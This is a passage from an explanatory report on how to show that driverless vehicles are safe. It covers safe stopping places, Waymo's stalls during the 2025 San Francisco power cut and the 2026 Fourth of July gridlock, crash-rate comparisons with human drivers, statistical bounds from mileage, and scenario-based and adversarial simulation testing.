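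A stop on the shoulder is much safer once the vehicle is there. If only one passing driver in ten million drifts into the stopped vehicle, it can stop once every 14,000 hours and still meet the same target. But the vehicle may have to cross several lanes first, which requires steering, a view to the side and a gap in each lane. A cyclist may also be near the kerb, or people may be standing beside a broken-down car. Many bridges and tunnels have no shoulder.

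The vehicle can also drive on to a car park or a quiet side street, where passengers can get out without stepping into traffic and the vehicle doesn't block anybody. But it needs working sensors, a working planner and working brakes to get there. If it is stopping because fog is blocking its sensors, driving another two kilometres is more dangerous than stopping sooner.

The best place to stop depends on what has gone wrong, and the vehicle may have misjudged that. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car stopped and then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it. It dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), and she was critically injured, according to Occupy SF's *‘Stuck and Confused’ Waymo Robotaxis Snarl San Francisco Traffic During Massive Blackout*.

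The car moved out of the traffic to reach a safe state, but it had not recognised that a person was beneath it, and the manoeuvre caused serious further injury. Moving out of the traffic is sensible after most collisions, but a proof that treats pulling over as safe must also require the ground under the car to be clear.

The usual definition of a minimal risk condition doesn't exclude poor stopping places. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has spent four years pushing for a minimum standard in SAE J3016. He says a robotaxi that pauses in an active lane to wait for help, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs in J3016's level 3 rather than level 4. A level 4 system handles its own failures, while level 3 requires a person who is ready to take over. If Smith is right, some vehicles with no one in the driver's seat still depend on a human fallback.

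### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). At about 5 p.m., requests began arriving faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at the junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

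In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) counted 829 of its vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the state's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it. Waymo says the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused stops with vehicles. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals agrees with the filing.

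SFCTA also reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes for an answer. Neither the filing nor SFCTA's account mentions an injury. A 40-minute wait for an ambulance could easily be fatal, but the formula for a safe plan would not capture the delay, because nothing touched the stationary car.

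The sixth premise failed because the cars stopped in unsafe places to wait for help, and because help came too slowly. The planner was not the main problem, since it could mostly handle crossing a dark junction.

A simple model shows how quickly a surge in requests can overwhelm remote assistance. Suppose 800 cars share 20 assistants, and each request takes half a minute to answer, so the team can answer 2,400 an hour. If each car requests help once every two hours, the team receives only 400 requests an hour and most assistants are idle. Now suppose a power cut makes each car request help after every six minutes of driving. The team can still answer only 2,400 requests an hour, or one per car every 20 minutes. Each car therefore drives for six minutes and waits for 14, so about 560 of the 800 cars are stationary at any moment.

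Smith suggests that bad queue management can make such delays longer. Some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants would have had to free them in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats every car separately. He also notes that a car might reject everything an assistant recommends.

The connection between a car and its remote assistants can also fail. The power cut knocked out mobile networks too, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A car without a connection can't receive an answer, however many assistants are available.

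Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to tell every car that a district has no power. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), a Waymo manager explained that cars in such a district no longer need to send requests at dark junctions. This probably prevents the same backlog, but it also removes a check that Waymo had introduced out of caution. Whether that matters depends on how often assistants prevented mistakes. According to Waymo's filing, only an expert's review of each stop could show with certainty whether the car had needed help. If assistants overruled the cars in, say, one of every 1,000 requests, 7,000 unchecked crossings would include about seven mistakes.

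### The Fourth of July

Seven months later, Waymos got stuck again, in traffic around the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. SlashGear put the number at about a dozen, while ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported dozens. Crowds and unexpected road closures left the cars with nowhere to go. Some stood in travel lanes until their batteries ran out, and tow trucks sent to collect them got stuck behind other stalled robotaxis, according to Mission Local's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026).

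ABC7 San Francisco reports no injuries. Waymo confirmed to NBC Palm Springs (2026) that one of its cars elsewhere, which was unoccupied, drove over a firework and caught fire. That was a different failure, probably of perception or of the rules for what a car may drive over.

The premise that a stopped vehicle can stay as it is failed in the traffic jam because a stationary electric car still uses energy. For instance, if its computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 3 kW, a battery with 12 kWh left lasts four hours. After that, the car can't move even when the road is clear. A planner that treats a standstill as safe indefinitely therefore needs a limit on waiting time, and the vehicle should leave for a charger or a parking space before reaching it.

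The cars also made the jam worse for one another. Sam Gebler, the president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED in *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) that Waymos sometimes travel in a long line, and if the first can't determine what to do, those behind it stop as well. Each car may still be following a plan that is safe by the formula.

### Emergency scenes

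On 8 July 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Vehicles had driven straight into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. The letter is good evidence that the problem exists, but it doesn't name a company, describe a particular incident or mention an injury, so it provides little evidence of how common or harmful the problem is.

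Two premises failed in these cases. A vehicle that doesn't recognise a flare has a perception problem, and one that stops in front of an ambulance has chosen a bad place to stop. NHTSA calls the inability to handle such scenes a functional insufficiency, a term from ISO 21448. It also rejects the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Excluding them from the ODD would achieve little, because a crash or a fire can turn any street into an emergency scene while the vehicle is already on it.

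San Francisco's fire department logged about 50 written reports of interference by driverless vehicles between January and early August 2023, according to City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). In some reports, vehicles stopped in front of crews or fire stations. In others, they drove into operations or hit or nearly hit equipment. Developers have therefore known about this hazard for years, although NHTSA describes the trend as recent.

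### Testing exits and stopping places

Engineers can test ODD monitoring by deliberately creating conditions outside the ODD. On a test track, they can switch off the traffic lights, flood a dip in the road or have an officer wave the vehicle into the opposite lane. They should record how long the vehicle takes to detect that it has left its ODD, what it does next and how often it reports leaving when it hasn't.

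Such tests can find faults quickly, but they can't easily show that missed exits are rare enough. Suppose a sudden exit occurs once in 100 hours of driving, and one missed exit in 1,000 is fatal. Even if the sixth premise's entire share of the risk were allotted to missed exits, the vehicle could miss only one exit in 60,000. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need 180,000 representative exits without a miss. A large fleet might collect that many in ordinary driving, but someone has to record them independently of the vehicle, as with missed pedestrians.

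To show that a vehicle can stop safely, the developer needs a map of the places where it can stop and evidence that it can reach them after a fault. In a 2 km tunnel without a shoulder, a damaged vehicle that can travel at only 5 m/s needs almost seven minutes to get out. A cautious planner would let the vehicle enter the tunnel only if it could still drive through after such a fault, or if stopping inside was acceptable. At a junction where the traffic lights are out, the vehicle should ask for help before it enters and wait where other traffic can pass.

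The map also has to record when stopping places are free. If each of five nearby places is free 80% of the time, and they fill up independently, all five are full about once in 3,000 attempts. On the night of a fireworks display, they are all full at once. Surveys on ordinary weekdays would therefore greatly overstate the chance of finding a free place on the nights when the vehicle most needs one.

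### Testing a whole fleet

Tests of single vehicles miss failures that affect all of them at once. Suppose each car needs somebody to fetch it on one day in 10,000. A fleet of 800 would then need about one retrieval every 12 days. If the failures were independent, 63 retrievals in one evening would practically never happen, but that many happened one evening in December 2025. The same power cut, closed road or faulty software update can stop every car in a district, and an average over many ordinary days doesn't reveal that risk.

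The developer therefore needs fleet-level tests. In simulation, engineers can switch off all the traffic lights in a district, close its main roads and cut its mobile network while hundreds of virtual cars drive there. They can measure how many cars block a lane, for how long, and whether an ambulance could get through. A smaller drill on real streets can check whether tow trucks arrive within the times assumed in the simulation. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency planning that covers these combinations, including overwhelmed assistants and retrieval crews. KQED reports that San Francisco's mayor wants companies to prove they are ready for large crowds and changing traffic patterns before they deploy.

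Remote assistance needs its own evidence. Engineers can disconnect a car at random points on its route and check whether it still reaches an acceptable stopping place. If it does, a slow answer from remote staff delays the car but doesn't make it unsafe. If it doesn't, the claim that the car has a safe plan depends on the staff and the network, and the developer has to show how many requests they can handle at once. California now requires companies to answer their emergency hotline within 30 seconds, according to GrowSF. This rule covers calls like those dispatchers made in December, but not the cars' own requests for help.

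Outsiders can't yet check most of this for Waymo. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to give its ratio of remote operators to vehicles or say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. In its regular reports to the state, Waymo also redacts where its cars stop away from the kerb and for how long, according to Hatlestad. Waymo voluntarily released the December total but maintains in its filing that the same data for other periods are confidential. The public therefore knows how often the cars stopped on one exceptional evening, but not how often they stop in a live lane on an ordinary day, which is the rate needed to calculate the risk from stopping.

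## What road mileage can show

Waymo keeps most of its records of stopped cars confidential, but it regularly publishes how far its cars have driven with nobody at the wheel and how often they have crashed. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way in five metropolitan areas, according to Waymo's safety web page. A crash record is relevant to all six premises because a missed pedestrian, a software bug and a badly chosen stopping place can each cause a collision. How much the record can establish about a type of failure depends on how rare that failure is.

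### The rule of three

Suppose that a failure has the same unknown probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance of completing all the trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,  so  p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. Under this rule, a developer needs 180,000 faultless exits from the ODD to show that the vehicle misses fewer than one in 60,000. The bound rises to about 4.7/n with one failure and about 7.8/n with three.

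*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this reasoning to road tests. American traffic then killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the public began using the vehicles.

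Fleets have since grown far beyond a hundred cars. Waymo's total reached 220.6 million miles at the end of March 2026, about 51 million more than three months earlier. At that pace, the fleet would drive 275 million miles in 16 months and 8.8 billion in 43 years. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a stricter target of one death per 10⁹ hours, which is one per 30 billion miles at 30 mph. Showing this from a record with no deaths would take 90 billion miles, or about 440 years at Waymo's pace.

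### From miles to planning cycles

A vehicle that plans 10 times a second and averages 30 mph completes 1,200 planning cycles per mile, or about 1.2 × 10¹¹ in 100 million miles. If someone had checked every cycle and found a safe plan each time, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ on the rate of cycles without a safe plan, or about one every 33 million miles.

Waymo's fleet now drives 33 million miles in two months, so even this perfect record would leave room for six such cycles a year. More mileage lowers the 3/n bound but never brings it to zero, and the claim that a vehicle always has a safe plan requires a rate of exactly zero.

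The number of cycles adds no evidence beyond the miles driven. Applying the rule directly to 100 million miles gives the same bound of one in 33 million miles. Neighbouring cycles also aren't independent, because they concern almost the same scene. On the rural road with the overtaking car, the ego vehicle had no safe plan for the 1.3 seconds before the crash, which is 13 cycles but only one event. If a developer counted cycles, a computer that planned ten times as often would appear to supply ten times the evidence, so the developer should count events per mile.

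Crash records don't count the moments when a vehicle has no safe plan. On the recorded drive near Munich, Pek and Althoff's safety layer failed 101 checks, yet the driver had no collision. Nobody has measured how often such moments end in a crash, but if one in 1,000 does, a fleet with a hundred crashes may have had 100,000 of them.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes the percentage difference between its crash rate and that of human drivers, and the number of crashes this difference represents. The counts in the table are calculated from those two figures. The intervals reflect chance variation in Waymo's count but not uncertainty in the human rate.

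| Outcome, through June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% | −79% to −85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% | −77% to −85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% | −85% to −99% |

The three serious crashes could be an undercount, because Waymo classifies them from police reports and marks a case as unknown until it has the report. The reduction also varies by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with an expected 404, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with an expected 169.

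A more independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined the crash reports that companies had to send to the federal regulator from July 2021 to December 2024. Those reports include trivial incidents that no human driver would mention to the police, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident.

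Driverless Waymos had 64 reportable or possibly reportable crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people driving in the same urban areas and years. Waymo's crash rate was therefore 68% lower, a ratio of 0.32 with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but it had only two crashes there.

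The result depends partly on the researchers' judgement. They marked 39 of the 64 crashes as "maybe" reportable, and leaving those out would increase the reduction to 88%. Waymo's rate would equal the human rate only if about 203 of its 372 driverless incidents had been reportable, and the researchers are unlikely to have misjudged so many.

A lower crash rate is only loosely related to whether a safe plan existed. Of the 64 crashes, the Waymo was stationary beforehand in 28, and Teoh and colleagues thought it was the main contributor in five and were uncertain about another five. Most of the crashes may therefore be compatible with legal safety.

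### Choosing the human benchmark

Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while the rates from Teoh and colleagues work out to 76% fewer. Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues use.

Underreporting explains part of this. By a federal estimate, people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. In Phoenix, this correction accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two benchmarks. In San Francisco, the benchmarks still differ by a factor of 3.6 after the correction, probably mostly because of location. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and people generally crash more often in dense districts. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, which includes quieter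 suburbs.

The weighting is reasonable, since a taxi that works downtown should be compared with people who drive downtown. But it also makes the benchmark depend on where Waymo's cars drive. The human injury rate for San Francisco fell from 7.25 to 6.71 between Waymo's March and June figures, probably because its cars were spending more time in safer districts. Without the weighting but with the correction for underreporting, the benchmark would be about 1.87. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 64% lower, although this comparison is rough because the periods differ.

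Researchers also have to use the same unit for the fleet and for human drivers. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Nationally, human drivers have 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

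Both benchmarks are averages over all drivers, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The UN regulation is stricter, requiring at least the performance of a competent human. Careful drivers who crashed 68% less often than average would match Waymo's result in the IIHS study. In other research, Waymo has compared its system with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so Waymo can't calculate their crash rate.

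Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because they have no passengers to injure. Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their recent California miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). In the IIHS sample, 81% of crashes involving an empty Waymo caused only property damage, compared with 55% when somebody was aboard. The airbag comparison depends much less on whether anyone is in the car, and it shows the same 82% reduction.

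The IIHS study isn't completely independent of Waymo, because its mileage comes from the company and Waymo's safety page quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". This is a weak reason to doubt the main result, since Waymo would have had to report three times its true mileage to hide a crash rate equal to the human one. A bigger limitation is that Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other operators publish little or no mileage. They found 41 comparable driverless crashes for Cruise but couldn't convert that count into a rate. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president describes the cars as safer "on a limited scale".

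### Too few fatal crashes to compare

The Waymos in the IIHS study had no fatal crashes. In the same areas, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one per 45 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would average 1.1 vehicles in fatal crashes over 50 million miles and would have none about a third of the time, so the clean record is almost no evidence about deaths.

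The newer mileage is stronger evidence, but it still doesn't establish that Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower than the human rate. At the same human rate, 271 million miles would lead to about six fatal crashes. Waymo's category "serious injury or worse" doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries, but it contains only three crashes, so at most three were fatal, leaving aside any cases still marked as unknown. A fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time. Waymo could strengthen the comparison by publishing fatal crashes as a separate category.

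The injury rate is a reasonable guide to the death rate only if the automated system reduces both by similar proportions. The system might prevent thousands of ordinary junction crashes and still have a rare fault that kills, such as failing to recognise a person under the car. That fault would hardly affect the injury rate until it caused several deaths.

### When old miles stop counting

The rule of three assumes that the failure probability stays the same, but developers keep changing the software. Suppose Waymo released a new version every month. At its recent pace, each version would drive about 17 million miles. With no failures, the upper bound on a version's failure rate would be one in 5.6 million miles, compared with one in 90 million if all 271 million miles counted.

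A developer can still use the older miles if it shows that the new version is no worse. Comparing both versions on the same recorded scenes can support this, but a software fix doesn't always work. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the known violations happened after the update. Waymo publishes its mileage by location but not by software version, so outsiders can't compare releases.

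New cities create a similar problem. Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area supply 64% of the 271 million miles, while Atlanta supplies 3%. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta because it had none in 8.6 million miles. But human drivers would average only about two serious crashes over that distance, and would have none about 15% of the time. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon start driverless operation in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Denver gets heavy snow, but Waymo says the cities in its crash data have no appreciable snowfall. Its ODD excludes widespread snow, so cars in Denver would have to stop in those conditions, and the existing miles provide little evidence about whether they would notice in time.

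The roads driven within a city also matter, and both crash comparisons exclude freeways. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because of two software faults, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerned closed freeway lanes. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that Waymo's filing lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without a collision. These eleven failures led to a national recall but added nothing to the crash count. Crash statistics also leave out cases where vehicles block emergency crews or pass school buses, as Streetsblog points out.

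The other fault concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. In May 2026, a Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, and the car drove on and hit another vehicle. Every car with the same software could make the same mistake in the same circumstances, so it's wrong to treat 4,488 vehicles as 4,488 independent drivers.

When an event affects a whole fleet at once, as the December power cut did, trials should be counted in events rather than miles. If a fleet has driven through five Fourth of July evenings without trouble, the exact 95% upper bound on its chance of trouble at the next one is 45%, however many cars took part.

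### Combining mileage with earlier evidence

Before road testing begins, proofs, component tests and simulations already provide some reason to think that failures are rare. Bayesian statistics can combine that evidence with the mileage, but it normally requires a prior, which is a full probability distribution over possible failure rates. Few assessors could justify one, and a conveniently chosen prior can produce almost any answer.

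In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support. The method then uses the prior that gives the lowest final confidence among those that fit these beliefs. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to automated driving.

Let *p* be the highest acceptable rate of fatal crashes per mile. Before driving starts, the assessor has confidence *θ* that the true rate is at most *ε*, which is lower than *p*. The least favourable prior puts all of this confidence on exactly *ε* and all of the remaining doubt just above *p*, where a clean record is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. After *n* miles without a fatal crash, the confidence that the rate is at most *p* is at least:

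θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

For example, let *p* be one fatal crash per 100 million miles and *ε* one per billion miles. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence, 83 million clean miles raise it to 95%, whereas the rule of three requires 300 million. If the assessor starts at 50%, reaching 95% takes 327 million. Earlier evidence therefore reduces the miles needed only if it is strong, and someone has to justify the 90% starting confidence.

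A fatal crash reduces the confidence to zero under the least favourable prior, because the assessor never excluded a true rate of practically zero, which a crash would contradict. To avoid this, the assessor also has to justify a lowest believable rate. If that rate is one per 10 billion miles, a fatal crash within the first 83 million miles leaves a guaranteed confidence of only 17%.

Under this method, mileage can raise confidence that the vehicle rarely lacks a safe plan within its ODD, but not that it never does. Suppose the assessor starts out 90% confident that it never does. The method allows the other 10% of probability to fall on a failure rate so low that no feasible mileage would reveal it. A clean record then leaves the guaranteed confidence at 90%, whether the fleet has driven a million miles or a billion.

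### Logs that bear more directly on the claim

An ADS with a safety layer like the one in Munich could record three quantities that provide much more information about safe plans than crashes do.

- Cycles in which the layer found no new verified plan, and how long each such period lasted. The vehicle may still have had its stored plan, so the log should also record whether that plan remained valid.
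- Activations of the fallback, meaning the moments when the vehicle began the emergency part of its stored plan. The log should include the speed, the braking and the remaining distance to other road users.
- Violations of the behavioural assumptions, such as a lead car that braked harder than the assumed limit. After each one, the log should show whether the vehicle found a plan that was safe under the wider assumptions.

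These events are probably far more common than injury crashes, so a fleet could measure them quickly. If fallbacks happened once in 1,000 miles, Waymo's fleet would record about 560 a day at its recent pace. If they were independent, one day of data would be enough to estimate the rate to within about 8%, and engineers could detect a bad software release before anybody was hurt. Engineers could also use the logs to see which premise had become less reliable. A rise in assumption violations points to other road users as the cause, while a rise in failed checks on quiet roads points to the planner.

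No operator appears to publish any of these quantities. Waymo offers more data than its competitors, but its four downloadable files contain only miles by location, crash identifiers, comparisons with human benchmarks and a finer geographical breakdown of miles. Waymo's trajectory-checking layer presumably rejects some plans, and the company could report how often. Those figures would be harder to interpret than the Munich ones because the layer is partly learned.

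Developers would need to publish their assumptions with the counts. A developer that lowered the assumed braking of lead cars from 8 to 5 m/s² would immediately have fewer failed checks, although the road would be no safer. It would also have more assumption violations, so an outsider who could see both counts would notice the change.

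## What scenario tests and simulation can show

Driving on roads produces evidence slowly because dangerous situations are rare. On a test track or in a simulator, engineers can recreate the seconds before a crash thousands of times and vary the speeds and distances. But these tests cover only the situations someone chose to include, and a system that passes them may still fail in others.

### From a description to a test

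Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, distinguish three levels of detail.

- A functional scenario describes a situation in words. In their example, a car follows a truck in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve.
- A logical scenario replaces the words with ranges of values for the lane width, the radius of the curve and the position of each vehicle. It can also include probabilities and conditions, such as that the truck must be ahead of the car.
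- A concrete scenario picks one value from each range, for instance a radius of 700 metres and a truck 50 metres ahead.

Engineers can run only concrete scenarios. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) explains that a concrete scenario becomes a test case when engineers add pass/fail criteria.

A developer's report that its system "passed the cut-in scenario", in which another car moves into the lane just ahead, could refer to one test or 10,000. Even the term "concrete scenario" is ambiguous. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes concrete scenarios that fix every trajectory from those that fix only certain attributes. Two cut-ins with the same starting speeds and distance can count as one scenario of the second kind, even if one driver drifts into the lane and the other swerves.

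### Where scenarios come from

Crash records show which situations human drivers handle badly. Automated vehicles also fail in other ways, such as stopping for a police officer and then driving on because crossing traffic has hidden the officer. A scenario library built from human crashes would therefore probably omit some of the situations that automated vehicles handle worst.

Recordings of ordinary driving contain many more events. In SHRP2, an American study, more than 3,000 volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and radar over two years. Software flagged possible near-crashes mainly from hard braking and similar signs, so it missed most drivers who saw the danger early and slowed gently, as well as those who never noticed it and were lucky. Engineers can assign each recorded event to a logical scenario, or create a new one if none fits, as *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based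 Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes.

Experts can add hazards that nobody has recorded, and they often choose the test parameters too. For cut-ins at motorway ramps, *Development of Test Cases for Automated Vehicle Driving Safety Assessment* selected parameters by surveying professionals who develop or assess automated vehicles. It capped the automated vehicle's speed at the legal limit and varied it in steps of 10 km/h. These steps are quite coarse, since the braking distance at 8 m/s² grows by about 5 metres between 50 and 60 km/h. A system could therefore pass at both speeds with one manoeuvre but fail at a speed in between, where it switches to another.

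### Counting 10⁸² situations

The estimate of 10⁸² traffic situations by Pek and colleagues comes from a simple count of variables:

- 10 road users with 4 variables each (two for position, one for speed and one for orientation) make 40.
- 5 lanes with 3 variables each (width, curvature and rate of change of curvature) make 15.
- The ego vehicle has 8: the same four as other road users, plus yaw rate, slip angle, tyre friction and mass.

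With 20 possible values for each of these 63 variables, the number of combinations is:

20⁴⁰ × 20¹⁵ × 20⁸ = 20⁶³ ≈ 9 × 10⁸¹

A simulator that checked a billion situations a second would need about 3 × 10⁶⁵ years.

The count greatly overstates the work, because many combinations are impossible, such as two cars in the same place, and many others are practically the same. Five lanes of one road have nearly the same shape, so 3 variables can often replace 15. If only two of the ten road users can reach the ego vehicle in the next few seconds, 19 variables remain, or about 5 × 10²⁴ combinations. Testing a single type of manoeuvre takes far fewer combinations. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, simulated low-speed cut-ins with 60 distances, 18 sideways speeds, 6 speeds for the ego vehicle and 5 for the other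 car. That makes 32,400 combinations, which a computer can easily run.

But the count covers only a single instant. If each of ten road users chooses once a second whether to brake, accelerate or hold its speed, the next five seconds can unfold in 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, ways from each starting situation. The count also omits weather, light and what people and vehicles look like, all of which can affect perception.

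Engineers also can't always assume that similar situations end similarly. Mattas and colleagues found cut-ins in which a fast ego vehicle passes safely if it keeps its speed, because it is already ahead when the slow car drifts into its lane. A small change in relative speed makes a crash unavoidable. A neural network may add other abrupt changes in outcome that nobody can predict from the physics.

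### Measuring coverage

Since engineers can't test every combination, they need a measure of how much they have covered. One measure is whether every pair of values from different variables appears in at least one test. With 63 variables of 20 values each, this takes at least 400 tests, because any two variables have 400 combinations. But any three variables have 8,000 combinations, so 400 tests cover at most 5% of them. If a system fails only when there is a low sun, a wet road and a white lorry, the tests will probably miss the failure. Menzel and colleagues note that such combinatorial methods produce tests systematically but provide no way to determine meaningful coverage.

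Engineers can also use recorded traffic to estimate how incomplete their catalogue of scenarios is, which a count of completed tests doesn't show. Suppose they sort 200,000 recorded encounters into types, and 400 types occur exactly once. Under the Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about 400 in 200,000, or 0.2%. A vehicle with 100 encounters an hour would then meet a new type about every five hours. Most new types will be harmless, and the estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide encounters into types.

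### Searching for failures

An adversarial search looks for crashes directly by letting a program control the other road users and rewarding it when the ego vehicle crashes. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) let a neural network control the eight cars nearest the ego vehicle. Every tenth of a second, each car had 33 possible actions: 31 levels of acceleration or braking and a lane change to either side. The eight cars therefore had about 1.4 × 10¹² possible combinations at each step.

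Feng and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behaviour according to the rewards it receives. The ordinary method failed because crashes were too rare for the network to learn which actions had caused them. They therefore kept only the moments when a crash could soon follow, and joined them as if they were consecutive. This removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network then learned to cause crashes. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) addresses the same shortage of feedback with a risk field, which measures danger continuously instead of only when a crash happens.

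In one of the crashes, three cars surrounded the ego vehicle and closed in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used a similar case to reject absolute safety, so this crash may not reveal any fault in the system. Engineers have to check whether the other cars in each crash stayed within *W(s)*, the behaviours that the claim allows for.

A search can also keep finding the same fault. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, warn that reinforcement learning tends to exploit failures it has already found and leaves much of the space of failures unexplored. Their alternative tracks how thoroughly the search has explored each part of that space, and uses fast, crude simulators alongside detailed ones. They demonstrated it only in a simple grid world, so it may not work as well in realistic traffic.

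### Estimating how often failures happen

Crashes from an adversarial search are deliberately too common, so they don't directly give a rate. Importance sampling corrects for this. Let *P(x)* be the probability of a test run *x* in ordinary traffic and *q(x)* its probability in the adversarial test. After *n* runs, the estimated crash rate is:

(1/n) × the sum of P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over all runs xᵢ that end in a crash

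For example, suppose a violent cut-in happens once in a million ordinary runs, but the test stages it in one run in ten. Each resulting crash then counts as 1/100,000 of a crash. If 50 of 10,000 test runs end in such a crash, the estimated rate is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per ordinary run.

Feng and colleagues trained their simulated cars to make this estimate as precise as possible. Most of the cars drove normally, but selected ones made a dangerous move at selected moments. In runs of 400 metres on a two-lane highway, the vehicle being tested crashed about once in 6.3 million ordinary runs and once in 310 adversarial ones. To estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence, they needed 91,000 adversarial runs on average, about 2,100 times fewer than the 190 million ordinary runs otherwise required.

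They then drove a real car around two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic to what the car perceived. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 and 117 runs, whereas ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million runs on each track. This comparison gives the paper's highest reported speed-up, about 10⁵.

The method is unbiased, meaning it gives the same average result as ordinary simulated traffic, so it can't correct errors in that traffic. If no simulated driver ever travels the wrong way, the estimate omits all wrong-way crashes, however many runs there are. Feng and colleagues varied only the surrounding vehicles and the shape of the road, so their estimates don't cover other risks, such as weather. The estimate also depends on how the simulated cars learn. A version that gathered its training data with the same behaviour it was learning underestimated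 the crash rate.

### Finding no failure and proving there is none

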